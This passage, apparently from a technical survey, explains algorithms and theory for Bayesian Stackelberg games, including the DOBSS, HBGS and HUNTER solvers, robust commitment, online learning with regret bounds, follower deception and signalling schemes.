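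Each type's *z* variables form a table with a row for each leader action and a column for each follower action. The entries sum to 1, and the column for the chosen response must sum to at least 1, so every other column is zero. The chosen column then contains the leader's probabilities. The third constraint makes the row totals agree across types, so the leader commits to the same strategy against all of them.

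For the dog patrols, the program has 32 binary variables and about 25,000 continuous ones. The binary variables still allow 4,096 combinations, but a solver rarely has to try them all because it uses *branch and bound*. It first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which gives an easy linear program whose optimum is at least as high as the true one. It then fixes the binary variables one at a time and abandons any branch whose upper bound is no higher than the value of a commitment it has already found. In the worst case it still explores exponentially many branches, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

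DOBSS solved the four-type airport game within 80 seconds. Paruchuri and colleagues also tested it on random games in which a guard patrols two houses and a robber picks one to rob. With two houses in all and 14 types, DOBSS took less than a tenth of a second, while the 2006 method took about 1,000 seconds. With four houses, DOBSS solved the game with all 14 types within 400 seconds, while the 2006 method could not solve games with more than five types in half an hour. DOBSS was also faster than ASAP, an earlier heuristic that limits how finely the leader can randomise. ASAP sometimes wrongly reported that a game had no solution.

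In the same tests with four houses, the leader's best Bayes-Nash equilibrium gave it almost 8 per cent less than the best commitment. With two or three houses, there was no difference.

### Tighter bounds: HBGS and HUNTER

Branch and bound works well only when its upper bounds are tight, and those of DOBSS can be very loose. In the two-type game with equally likely types, the true optimum is 3.25. The first upper bound is also 3.25 with *M* = 1, the smallest safe value for this game. With *M* = 100 it rises to 3.98, almost the highest payoff in the table, because even a tiny fractional value of *q* satisfies the big-M constraints. Two later solvers compute their bounds differently.

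*Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe, 2011) presents HBGS, a solver that splits the types into groups, solves the game for each group, and passes two kinds of information up to the full game. The first is a list of responses that a type never makes, which rules out every response profile containing them. If each of five types has ten actions, and two of each type's actions are never best responses, the number of profiles falls from 100,000 to 32,768. The second is an upper bound for each remaining profile, which is the weighted average of the most the leader could get from each type if it faced that type alone.

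The two-type game shows how the bounds work. Alone, type A can bring the leader 3.5 by going Right and 2 by going Left. Type B can bring 3.25 and 2. If the types are equally likely, the bounds on the four profiles are:

| Type A | Type B | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3.375 |
| Right | Left | 2.75 |
| Left | Right | 2.625 |
| Left | Left | 2 |

HBGS solves the first profile, which gives 3.25, and discards the other three without solving them. Computing the bounds is not worthwhile here, because it takes four small linear programs to avoid solving three profiles. But with ten types and ten actions each, 100 small programs can provide bounds for ten billion profiles.

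The fastest version of HBGS groups the types in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. With six types and 30 actions per player, it took 231 seconds on average, against 12,594 for DOBSS. With five actions per player, it solved games with 50 types in about 55 minutes. In games with six types, 50 actions and payoffs of up to 100, stopping at a commitment within five units of the optimum cut the time from about 12 hours to 52 minutes. The actual loss was under 2 per cent.

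Jain and colleagues also adapted the method to air marshals, where the leader has too many actions to list. Ten marshals and 100 flights allow about 1.7 × 10¹³ joint schedules. Their variant, HBSA, starts with a few schedules and adds new ones only when they would improve the commitment. It solved games with 70 targets and five types in under five hours.

*A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty* (Yin and Tambe, 2012) presents HUNTER, an algorithm that computes a bound taking all the types into account at once. In the paper's example, one guard protects two targets. The leader gets 1 if the attacker goes to the guarded target, 0 if an attack on Target 1 succeeds and −1 if an attack on Target 2 succeeds. Type 1, with probability 0.84, attacks Target 1 if the guard is there at most two-thirds of the time. Type 2, with probability 0.16, switches to Target 2 once the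 guard is at Target 1 more than half the time.

The leader's payoff from each type jumps down at the type's switching point. HUNTER covers each payoff curve with the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. It adds the covers together, weighted by the types' probabilities, and uses a linear program to find the highest point of the sum. In the example, that point is at two-thirds, where the upper bound is 0.56. The actual payoff of this commitment is about 0.507, because the leader's payoff from type 2 there is −1/3, while the cover's value is 0.

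HUNTER then splits on type 2's response. If type 2 attacks Target 1, the guard can be there at most half the time, and the bound falls to 0.5, so HUNTER discards this branch. If type 2 attacks Target 2, the bound is 0.507, which the leader has already achieved, and the search ends. In larger games, HUNTER explores the branch with the highest bound first. It also breaks the bound calculation into one small problem per type and reuses the results in later branches.

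| Solver | Published | Types | Leader × follower actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 method on the transformed game | 2006 | 2 | 784 × 8 | under 20 minutes |
| DOBSS | 2008 | 4 | 784 × 8 | under 80 seconds |
| HBGS | 2011 | 50 | 5 × 5 | 55 minutes |
| HUNTER | 2012 | 200 | 5 × 5 | 19 minutes |

The first two run times come from the same week of airport data, and the other two from separate experiments on random games. In Yin and Tambe's own comparison, HUNTER solved 50-type games in an average of 17.7 seconds, while neither HBGS nor DOBSS finished within an hour. With 200 types, there are about 10¹³⁹ response profiles, but HUNTER explored only about 5,300 branches.

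That is less surprising given that the leader had only five actions. The bound of Personnat and colleagues implies that at most on the order of 10¹⁸ of those profiles can occur. The solvers slow down much sooner when the number of leader actions also grows. With ten types and 13 actions per player, HUNTER took 108 seconds.

These run times are now out of date. The search method that Personnat and colleagues published in 2025 runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of leader actions. Other work seeks better integer programming formulations. *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations* does this for the defence of critical infrastructure. A formulation is *perfect* if letting its binary variables take fractional values never raises the optimum, so that one linear program solves the problem. No efficient method can produce compact perfect formulations for all Bayesian Stackelberg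 games unless P equals NP.

### Infinitely many types

Experts are more likely to say that an attacker values a target at between 6 and 8 than to list a few exact types. If payoffs can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many types. In *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe studied security games in which each of the attacker's payoffs follows a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve.

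The natural approach is to draw a sample of attackers and treat each as a type. An exact solver based on DOBSS could handle only seven sampled types in the experiments, and its commitments were poor. The best-performing method tested, Greedy Monte Carlo, is approximate and used up to 10,000 samples. It starts with no protection anywhere and repeatedly adds a little coverage to the target where it helps the leader most. The method tracks each sampled attacker's best and second-best targets to work out quickly when extra coverage would make that attacker switch. It handled games with 100 targets, though it has no guarantee of being close to the optimum.

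Yin and Tambe applied HUNTER to the same kind of problem, and also allowed for guards who do not carry out the schedule exactly and attackers who misjudge it. Both errors are equivalent to changes in the payoffs, so each random draw still counts as a separate type. With five attacker types and 20 draws for each, HUNTER solved the resulting 100-type game in under four minutes.

### When the inputs are guesses

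An exact algorithm finds the best commitment for its inputs, but in security those inputs are partly guesswork. ARMOR's developers tested how much the schedule depends on them. Pita and colleagues changed the probability of one of two attacker types from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that the optimal schedule hardly changed. Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack, and the schedule again changed little or not at all.

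These tests are less reassuring than they look. The best commitment usually lies on a border where some follower type is indifferent between two actions, and those borders depend only on the follower's payoffs. Changing the prior or the leader's payoffs doesn't move the borders, so the optimum often stays the same. An error in the follower's payoffs does move them, and the leader's commitment may then fall on the wrong side of one.

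Kiekintveld and colleagues tested this kind of error. They computed the optimal commitment against an attacker with the average payoffs, then measured how it did against attackers drawn from the whole distribution. In many of their small games, it did worse than protecting every target equally. The dog-patrol game seems to have been less sensitive to wrong assumptions about the attacker. Its results barely changed when Taylor and colleagues let indifferent attackers choose at random or choose what was worst for the police.

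One remedy is to commit to a strategy some distance from the point where a follower type switches its response. Suppose the leader in the two-type game knows only that type B gets between 1/4 and 1/2 from going Right against Down, where the original game had 1/3. Type B then switches at some probability of Up between 1/5 and 1/3. A leader who commits to Up with probability 1/5 gets 3.2 whatever the true payoff. A leader who stays at 1/4 gets 3.25 if the true payoff is at least 1/3, but as little as 2.25 if it is lower and the types are equally likely.

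*Robust* methods do this systematically by maximising the leader's payoff in the worst case. BRASS assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose payoff to him is within some margin of the best one, and guards against the choice that is worst for the leader. RECON does the same for errors in carrying out or observing the schedule, up to a set limit. BRASS did about as well as the sampling methods in Kiekintveld and colleagues' small games, but only after the researchers had tried several margins to find a good one.

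Yin and Tambe compared HUNTER with both methods on 30 random games with small errors in execution and observation. With 100 samples, HUNTER had a higher average payoff in every game. The other two averaged about −5 across the games, and HUNTER beat them by 0.8 to 0.9 on average. But the payoffs were averaged over the same distribution that HUNTER sampled from, which suits a leader who trusts that distribution, and RECON is meant for leaders who don't.

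A leader can also hedge against a wrong prior. In the original two-type game, if the probability of type A could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, committing to Up half the time guarantees an expected payoff of only 3.2. Committing to Up a quarter of the time gives 3.25 for every probability in that range, so a cautious leader would choose it. As the leader allows for a wider range of priors, this approach gets closer to planning for the least favourable type.

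The attacker may also not know the commitment. This may not matter much at airports like Los Angeles, where any patrol can guard any single target. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in such games every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the police can use the same strategy whether or not the attacker has watched them. Their proof assumes an attacker of one known type who attacks one target. It does not extend to all air marshal schedules, in which one marshal covers several flights.

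Attackers may also see some security measures and miss others, such as plainclothes officers. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, the follower goes Right and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader plays a and b half the time each, the follower goes Left and the leader gets 6.5. If the follower cannot tell a from b, or c from d, the leader can no longer credibly promise to play b, because a always gives it more and the follower would not notice the switch. Its best strategy is then to play a and d half the time each, which gives it 3.5. Conitzer proved that finding the best such strategy is NP-hard even when the follower's type is known and the leader's actions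 are indistinguishable only in pairs.

Worst-case planning also becomes harder to define when several security agencies protect the same targets, because the worst case for one agency may be good for another (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022, *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*). A single leader who faces new followers every day can also estimate the prior from how they respond.

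## Learning what to commit to from repeated play

Suppose the leader in the two-type game knows both types' payoffs but not α, the probability that the follower is type A. If the game repeats, the leader can learn from earlier rounds. In each round, the leader commits to a strategy, chance draws a new follower, and the follower best responds to that commitment without considering later rounds. This is an *online Bayesian Stackelberg game*. With *type feedback*, the leader learns each follower's type after the round. With *action feedback*, the leader sees only the follower's action.

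If the leader plays Up a quarter of the time or less, both types go Right, so the leader learns nothing about α from their actions. If it plays Up half the time, type A goes Right and type B goes Left, so each action reveals the follower's type. When the types are equally likely, the leader earns 2.5 per round by playing Up half the time, 0.75 less than the 3.25 from its best commitment. When 90 per cent of followers are type A, playing Up half the time is the best commitment, so the leader learns without giving up any payoff.

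### Regret

*Regret* is the total payoff that the leader loses by not playing the best commitment *x*\* from the start. If it commits to *x*ₜ in round *t*, its regret over *T* rounds is

Reg(*T*) = Σₜ [*U*(*x*\*) − *U*(*x*ₜ)],

where *U* is the expected payoff under the true type probabilities. With equally likely types, a leader who plays Up half the time for 100 rounds and a quarter of the time afterwards has a regret of 75, however long the game lasts. A leader who never switches has a regret of 0.75*T*. Researchers call an algorithm *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than *T*, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

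The usual target is regret proportional to √*T*. After *t* rounds of type feedback, the leader's estimate of α is typically off by about 1/√*t*. The leader will then choose the worse of the two candidate commitments only if α is within about 1/√*t* of 7/8, where the two are equally good. This mistake lowers its expected payoff by twice the distance between α and 7/8. The loss in round *t* is therefore at most on the order of 1/√*t*, and the total over *T* rounds is at most on the order of √*T*.

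### Few samples, then a hard problem

Letchford and colleagues had studied learning in 2009, in the same work as their approximation results, but they measured the number of rounds instead of regret. Their method for an unknown prior needs only action feedback. For each type, the leader finds one commitment on each side of a border where only that type changes its response. The share of followers who switch between the two commitments equals the probability of that type. In the two-type game, the leader could play Up 24 per cent of the time and then 26 per cent, and the fall in the share going Right would equal the share of type B.

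With *K* types, the leader needs at most 2*K* such commitments, and the computation takes polynomial time. But the leader must hold each commitment long enough to measure the shares. Measuring a 10 per cent share with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 rounds.

If the leader faces a single type whose payoffs it doesn't know, it can map that type's best-response regions. It tries random commitments until it has seen each of the follower's actions, then finds points on the borders between regions by repeatedly halving the line between two commitments that drew different responses. Enough points on a border determine the whole border. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions, but also in proportion to 1/*v*, where *v* is the smallest relevant region's share of all commitments. With several types, the leader must repeat each commitment until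 the type it is studying turns up, so learning is very slow if that type appears once in 1,000 rounds.

The number of rounds (the *sample complexity*) is separate from the running time. Letchford and colleagues point out that a leader who has learned everything it needs must still solve an NP-hard problem to find the best commitment. They also doubt that their approach suits security, where mistakes during learning may do too much harm, and think it is more practical in electronic commerce.

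### Many followers at once

Personnat and colleagues consider a leader who faces *N* followers in every round and knows their payoffs but not how likely their types are. In their algorithm for type feedback, the leader plays the commitment that would have done best against all the followers seen so far.

The leader only needs to estimate the average payoff of each commitment, not the probability of every combination of follower types. Estimating all those probabilities would take far too many rounds, since twenty followers with three types each have about 3.5 billion possible combinations. As in the single-follower case, the average payoff is a linear function of the commitment's *m* probabilities within each piece. A number of samples roughly proportional to *m* is enough to estimate all linear functions of *m* variables at once.

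Making the estimates accurate in every piece at once adds a term that depends only on the logarithm of the number of pieces. If the followers' payoffs do not depend on one another's actions, there are at most on the order of (*NKn*²)^*m* pieces, and the logarithm of this is *m* log(*NKn*²). The regret bound therefore depends on the number of followers only through a logarithm. In a game with three types, two actions per follower and 10,000 rounds, going from 20 to 40 followers raises the bound by about 2 per cent.

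Leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret bounds are:

| What the leader sees | Regret grows at most like |
|---|---|
| Types, which may be correlated across followers | the smaller of √(*mT*) and √(*K*^*N* · *T*) |
| Types, which are independent across followers | the smaller of √(*mT*) and √(*NKT*) |
| Actions only | the smaller of *K*^*N* · √*T* and √(*m* · (*NKn*²)^*m* · *T*) |

No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(min(*m*, *NK*) · *T*), even with type feedback. The proof for one follower pairs up the types and makes one type in each pair slightly more common than the other. The leader has to guess which type in each pair to favour, and a wrong guess slightly reduces its utility in every round. If the difference in frequency is about √(*K*/*T*), the leader cannot reliably detect it within *T* rounds, and the losses add up to about √(*KT*).

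With action feedback, the algorithm treats each piece like a slot machine with unknown winnings. Every commitment within a piece draws the same responses, so the leader can use observations from one to estimate the payoffs of the others. The leader plays the piece with the highest estimate after adding a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as it gathers data there. It therefore tries neglected pieces without spending many rounds on bad ones. The regret bound is much worse than for type feedback because the leader may have to try every piece, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with *m*. Personnat and colleagues leave open whether regret polynomial in *N*, *K* and *m* is possible with action feedback.

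Even with type feedback, running time can grow much faster than regret as the number of leader actions increases. The leader solves up to one linear program per piece in every round. In the earlier example with 20 types, going from three leader actions to 21 raises the maximum number of pieces from 211 to over a million, but raises the regret bound only by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. If the followers' types are independent, an algorithm that estimates each follower's type probabilities separately has lower regret when *NK* is smaller than *m*, but it then optimises over all *K*^*N* combinations of types.

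### Unknown types with unknown payoffs

Bollini and colleagues drop the assumption that the leader knows the followers' payoffs. If the payoffs are numbers of *B* bits each, then with action feedback there are games in which any algorithm has regret on the order of 4^*B* over about 4^*B* rounds, even when the numbers of actions and types are small and fixed. For 32-bit payoffs that is around 10¹⁹ rounds. The proof constructs about 4^*B* games, each with a different tiny region outside which the leader earns nothing. Outside that region the leader sees the same responses in every game, so it can only try the regions one by one. Letchford and colleagues had avoided this problem by ignoring regions below a certain size.

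With type feedback, the leader can study each type separately, and Bollini and colleagues give a no-regret algorithm. It works in epochs, each with a precision ε that starts at 1/*K* and halves every time. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In each epoch the leader does three things:

1. It plays any remaining candidate commitment for about 1/ε² rounds and counts the types. It sets aside those with an estimated probability below 2ε, unless it has already studied them, because they appear too rarely to study and matter little to the average.
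2. It finds the best-response regions of the newly included types, but only within the remaining candidates. It repeats each test commitment until the type in question appears, which takes about 1/ε rounds.
3. It estimates the payoff of every remaining candidate and discards those that fall more than 9*K*ε below the best estimate.

With high probability, the leader always keeps an optimal commitment, and every commitment it keeps is within 14*K*ε of the optimum. Later epochs can be longer because the remaining commitments are better. In the two-type game with equally likely types, a leader with accurate estimates who discards every commitment more than 0.1 below the best would keep only commitments to play Up between 15 and 25 per cent of the time.

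For a fixed number of leader actions, the regret grows like *K*²√*T*, plus a term that is polynomial in *n*, *K* and *B* and only logarithmic in *T*. The growth in *T* matches the lower bound of Personnat and colleagues. The regret can grow exponentially with the number of leader actions, which is unavoidable even against a single type. With known payoffs and type feedback, extra leader actions mainly increase computing time, but here they also increase the number of rounds needed to learn. However, the leader optimises only once per epoch, and a million rounds contain at most 11 epochs.

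### Followers who mislead the leader

These algorithms all assume that followers consider only the current round. That is reasonable if each follower appears once, but a poacher who returns to the same park every month may act against their immediate interest to influence later patrols.

If the follower's type never changes and the leader knows the *K* possible types, Letchford and colleagues' method takes *K* rounds. The leader tries the best commitment against each type in turn and keeps the one that gave it the highest payoff. In the two-type game, it would play Up a quarter of the time in one round and half the time in the other. When the leader plays Up half the time, a type A follower is indifferent, so it can go Left without lowering its payoff in that round. The leader then concludes that it faces type B and settles on a quarter, and the follower gets 3/4 in every later round instead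 of 1/2.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows how much a follower can gain by imitating another type. In its example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and faces a poacher of two equally likely types. A type A poacher gains 3 from an unguarded area 1 and 1/3 from an unguarded area 2, type B gains 1 from either, and both lose 1 if caught. The ranger gets 1 for a catch in area 1, 0.99 for a catch in area 2 and −1 otherwise. Against type A, the ranger's best commitment is to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives the ranger 1/2 and the poacher 0 on average. Against type B, it should split its time equally, which gives it 0. If a type A poacher behaves like type B, the ranger can't tell the types apart and splits its time equally, so the type A poacher gets 1 instead of 0.

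The ranger does better by announcing in advance how it will use what it learns. It still splits its time almost equally against a poacher who behaves like type B, but spends very slightly more of it in area 1, so that a real type B prefers area 2. A type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must now attack area 2 as well, where it expects to lose 1/3, so it stops pretending. The ranger averages 0.2475, compared with 0 from the best single commitment. Gan and colleagues prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it within any useful factor.

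In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), a follower can behave as if it had any payoffs, not only those of a real type. In one of the paper's games, the leader gets 1 from Up and Left and 0 otherwise. The follower gets 1 from Left against Down, 0 from Left against Up, and a fixed amount *c* from Right. If *c* is 0.01, the leader can play Up 99 per cent of the time and the follower will still choose Left, for a payoff of 0.01. If the same follower behaves as though *c* were 0.99, the leader can play Up only 1 per cent of the time if the follower is to choose Left, and the follower gets 0.99.

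The main limit on such deception is the leader's *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee whatever the follower does. The follower can steer the leader to any commitment and response that give the leader at least this much. In the original two-by-two game the maximin payoff is 2. A follower who always plays Left gets the leader to play Up every time. This raises the follower's payoff from 1/2 to 1 and cuts the leader's from 3.5 to 2, which is what the leader would get without commitment. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can compute its best pretence in polynomial time, so deceiving the leader is computationally much easier than defending against deception.

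### Does learning help against a strategic follower?

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who plays *T* rounds against one follower of fixed, unknown type. The leader announces a policy that sets its commitment in each round based on the follower's past actions, and the follower chooses the sequence of actions that maximizes its own total payoff.

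Economists had found that if a seller repeatedly offers an item to a patient buyer whose valuation never changes, no policy earns more than charging the best single price every time. The seller could replace any policy with a one-off sale in which it asks the buyer for its valuation, works out in which rounds a buyer with that valuation would buy, and carries out one of the *T* rounds at random. The buyer would have no reason to lie, and the seller's expected revenue would equal the policy's average per round. Roger Myerson's work on auctions implies that no such sale can earn more than the best single price.

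This result no longer holds after a small change to the game. Suppose the buyer values the item at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability, but the seller can only charge 22, 40 or 61, or randomise among them. The best fixed commitment has an average price of 35 and earns 23.3 per round. Over two rounds, the seller can do better by charging 61 first, then charging 61 again if the buyer accepts and an average of 35 if not. A buyer who values the item at 96 gains 70 in total by buying twice at 61, but only 61 by rejecting the first offer and buying at the lower price, so this buyer accepts the first offer. The seller earns 26.2 per round on average.

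Albert and colleagues prove that learning helps in a long enough game if two conditions hold. At the best fixed commitment, some group of types must choose actions that no other type would choose, and the leader must prefer a different commitment against that group alone. The leader plays the fixed commitment until the last round and only then uses what it has learned. To benefit from the last round, a follower outside the group would have to act against its interests in all the earlier ones, and in a long game it would lose more than it gained.

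When follower payoffs are random, under mild conditions, the probability that a game fails this test falls in proportion to 1/*K*. In simulations of 100 random games per setting, 33 to 73 per cent passed with two types, and 60 to 99 per cent with five. This is good evidence that pricing is a special case, although real games are not random. The proof also guarantees only some gain, which may be tiny on average if it is confined to the last round.

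The best policies gained more in small experiments. In 50 random games with two follower types, the leader's average payoff rose from 0.90 in a single round to 0.95 per round over three rounds. Some of that gain may come from being able to promise future rewards, which would help even a leader who knew the follower's type.

Computing the best policy is much harder than computing one commitment, because the policy must specify a commitment for every possible history. With five follower actions, there are almost two million histories by the tenth round. The exact solver took about two seconds for two rounds and an hour for four, and did not finish five rounds within three hours. A simpler policy that learns only from the first three rounds took about 75 minutes to compute for seven rounds. In games of up to four rounds, where both policies could be computed, its average payoff matched the exact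 policy's to two decimal places.

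## A leader who offers a menu, signals or payments

The hardness results for one leader apply when the leader must make the same commitment to every follower type. Some leaders can instead offer a menu of commitments. A leader who may offer lotteries over commitments can compute the best menu in polynomial time.

### Asking the follower for its type

In the simplest menu, the leader announces one commitment for each type, asks the follower for its type, and plays the matching commitment. Gan and colleagues treat the ordinary Bayesian Stackelberg game as the special case in which all the commitments are the same. The ranger in their example also used a menu, but a poacher who claimed to be type B had to attack where type B would. It is harder to get a truthful report from a follower who may act freely afterwards.

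The two-type game shows the difficulty. The leader would like to play Up half the time against type A and a quarter of the time against type B. If it offers both commitments, the types expect:

| | Up half the time | Up a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Type A** | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| **Type B** | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each type prefers the offer meant for the other. Type A claims to be type B and goes Right, which gives the leader 3.25. Type B claims to be type A and goes Left, which gives the leader 1.5. If the types are equally likely, the leader averages 2.375, less than the 3.25 it gets by committing to a quarter for both types.

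No other menu helps in this game, even one with lotteries. Suppose first that the probability α of type A is 7/8, where not knowing the type reduces the leader's payoff most. The leader's payoff from type A and type A's own payoff add up to at most 4. Type A can take type B's offer, and if that offer is to play Up with probability *p*, type A gets the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The leader therefore gets at most 4 minus that amount from type A. Weighting this bound by 7/8 and the leader's payoff from type B at *p* by 1/8 gives a total of at most 3.25, which the leader already gets with a single commitment. A lottery over values of *p* averages such totals, so it can't exceed 3.25 either.

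The result extends to every other α because the payoff from any given menu is linear in α. That payoff is at most 3.25 at α = 0 and α = 7/8, and at most 3.5 at α = 1, so it never exceeds the payoff from the best single commitment.

### Myerson's linear program

*Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) summarises a more general scheme that Roger Myerson described in 1982. The leader announces a policy and the follower reports a type. The leader then draws an action for itself and a recommended action for the follower together, with probabilities that depend on the report, and tells the follower only the recommendation. A follower who knows the policy can work out from the recommendation how likely each leader action is, so in effect the leader draws a commitment at random and reveals which one it drew.

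Myerson showed that a single leader loses nothing by using a scheme of this form in which followers report truthfully and obey. This is the *revelation principle*. Suppose the leader had set up something more elaborate, such as a questionnaire followed by rounds of haggling. Each type would have some best way of handling it. The leader can instead ask for the type, go through the original procedure on the follower's behalf, and recommend the action that the type would have ended up taking. Lying would only make the leader handle the procedure as another type would, which the follower could already have done itself. (The simple argument fails when several leaders compete for the same follower.)

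Write *z*_θ(*a*, *b*) for the probability that the leader plays *a* and recommends *b* after a report of θ. The best policy solves this program:

maximise Σ_θ μ(θ) Σₐ Σ_b *z*_θ(*a*, *b*) · *L*(*a*, *b*)

subject to Σₐ Σ_b *z*_θ(*a*, *b*) · *F*_θ(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ_b max_c Σₐ *z*_η(*a*, *b*) · *F*_θ(*a*, *c*) for all types θ and η,

where the *z* are non-negative and sum to 1 for each type. The left side of the constraint is what type θ gets by being honest and obedient. The right side is the most it can get by reporting η and then choosing whichever action *c* suits it best after each recommendation *b*. When η equals θ, the constraint says that an honest follower has no reason to disobey.

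A follower who lies about its type can use any rule for turning recommendations into actions, and with ten actions there are ten billion such rules. The program stays small because the liar's best action after one recommendation does not depend on what it would do after another. This lets the leader replace each maximum with one extra variable that must be at least as large as each of the *n* sums. With 20 types, 21 leader actions and two follower actions, the program has 1,640 variables and about 2,000 constraints, even though there are more than a million possible response profiles.

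DOBSS, the airport solver, computes the same tables of *z* values. Myerson's program omits DOBSS's binary variables and its requirement that the row totals agree across types, and adds truthfulness constraints.

### One commitment, one per type, or a lottery

Myerson assumed that the leader chooses from a finite list. In *Generalized Principal-Agency*, Gan and colleagues allow any convex set of strategies, such as all mixed strategies or all payment schedules. They prove that the leader still needs only one commitment for each pair of reported type and recommended action. If the leader randomizes between two commitments but recommends the same action after both, it can replace them with their average. An honest follower still wants to obey, the leader does at least as well, and a follower who lies about its type learns less than before. The best policy therefore has a short description, and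 their algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

If payments have no upper limit, an exact optimum may not exist, because the leader may always gain by promising a larger sum with a smaller probability. The algorithm then brings the leader's payoff as close to its supremum as the leader wishes.

Gan and colleagues compare three kinds of commitment:

| What the leader announces | Finding the best one |
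|---|---|
| One mixed strategy for everyone | NP-hard, even to within a factor of *K*^(1−ε) |
| One mixed strategy per reported type | NP-hard, even to within a factor of *K*^(1−ε) |
| A lottery over mixed strategies per reported type | Polynomial time |

The game behind their hardness proof for one strategy per type also shows why lotteries help. Take a graph and give each vertex *v* an equally likely follower type and two leader actions, Pick *v* and Pass *v*. The leader gets 1 if the follower plays In and 0 if it plays Out. Leaving aside a third follower action that never pays more than Out, type *v* gets:

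| Type *v*'s payoff | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| **Pick *v*** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Pass *v*** | 0 | 1 |
| **Pick a neighbour of *v*** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Anything else** | 0 | 0.1 |

Type *v* plays In only if the leader is certain to play Pick *v*, so a single commitment gets at most one type to play In. With a separate commitment for each reported type, the leader can play Pick *v* for some types and Pass *v* for the rest. It cannot pick two neighbours, because each would claim to be the other and get 1 instead of 0.1. The picked vertices must therefore form an independent set, and the leader again has to find the largest one.

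Suppose that when the follower reports type *v*, the leader draws Pick *v* with probability π(*v*) and Pass *v* otherwise, then tells the follower which it drew. An honest type *v* expects a payoff of 1 − 0.9π(*v*), but would expect 0.1 + 0.9π(*w*) if it posed as its neighbour *w*. Honesty is optimal as long as π(*v*) + π(*w*) is at most 1, which is a linear constraint. If each π had to be 0 or 1, this would be the independent set problem again, but lotteries allow fractions.

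With five vertices in a ring, a single commitment earns 1/5, the best menu without lotteries earns 2/5, and a lottery menu that picks each type half the time earns 1/2. If the graph has 1,000 vertices and joins every pair, a single commitment and the best menu without lotteries each earn 1/1,000, while the lottery menu still earns 1/2. The lottery menu is easier to compute and earns more. A leader who can make only one commitment can't use it, but its value is an upper bound on what that commitment could earn.

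### Signals about a move already made

A leader who must act before meeting the follower cannot tailor its actions to the follower's type, but it can still tailor what it reveals. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, gives the example of a large firm that must assign its research team to product 1 or product 2, or send it on vacation. A start-up is working on product 1 with probability 0.55 (type 1) or on product 2 with probability 0.45 (type 2), and decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, it loses 1 if the firm's team is working on the same product. Otherwise, type 1 gains 2 and type 2 gains 1. The firm gets 1 if the start-up stays out.

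The firm must put the team on product 1 at least two-thirds of the time to keep type 1 out, and on product 2 at least half the time to keep type 2 out. It cannot do both, so its best single commitment deters type 1 and earns 0.55.

Suppose the firm discovers the start-up's type after assigning the team. It can commit to each product half the time and tell type 2 nothing, so type 2 expects 0 from entering and stays out. It tells type 1 to stay out whenever the team is on product 1, and half the time when it is on product 2. Type 1 then believes that the team is on product 1 with probability 2/3, and obeys. Only in the remaining quarter of cases does it learn that its market is free. The firm earns 0.55 × 3/4 + 0.45, or 0.8625. (Xu and colleagues print 0.875, which is the figure for equally likely types.)

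If the firm must ask the follower's type, this scheme fails, because type 2 would claim to be type 1 to get the more informative messages. For any scheme in which both types report truthfully, let *s* and *t* be the probabilities that types 1 and 2 stay out. Whenever type 2 stays out, the team is on product 2 at least half the time, so type 1 could gain at least 1/2 in those cases by posing as type 2 and entering. An honest type 1 gets at most 2(1 − *s*), so *s* can be at most 1 − *t*/4. The same reasoning for type 2 gives *t* ≤ 1 − *s*/3. The best pair is *s* = 9/11 and *t* = 8/11, which earns the firm about 0.777.

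Xu and colleagues' scheme reaches this limit. The firm assigns the team to product 1 with probability 6/11, to product 2 with probability 4/11 and to a vacation with probability 1/11. On vacation the team competes with neither type, so the firm can use those days to reward either type for reporting honestly. With one commitment per reported type and no lotteries or signals, the firm would still earn only 0.55.

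The leader can find the best signalling policy with one linear program, whether it observes types or asks for them. The program is Myerson's, but it restores the requirement that row totals agree across types and, if the leader observes types, drops the truthfulness constraints between them. Signals don't help the leader if every type receives the same one, since the leader could instead commit to the mixed strategy that matches whichever resulting belief suits it best. They also don't help in zero-sum games, where the follower would use any information against the leader.

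Security games are harder because the program has variables for every leader action, and some defenders, such as air marshals, have too many actions to list. Xu and colleagues prove that finding the best signalling policy in security games is NP-hard even if each attacker type would consider at most four targets. But in fare evasion, where each traveller either rides free from one particular station or buys a ticket, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best policy if the leader need not rely on reports.

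These results assume that followers who are indifferent between reports tell the truth. Li and Zhu (2022), in *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry*, let an indifferent follower choose by a fixed rule, such as naming the first type on a list. The leader's payoff can then drop abruptly at the policy that would otherwise be best, so there may be no optimal policy, only policies whose payoffs come arbitrarily close to the upper limit. Their algorithm for finding one considers every way the types might misreport, up to *K*^*K* for *K* types.

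### Payments

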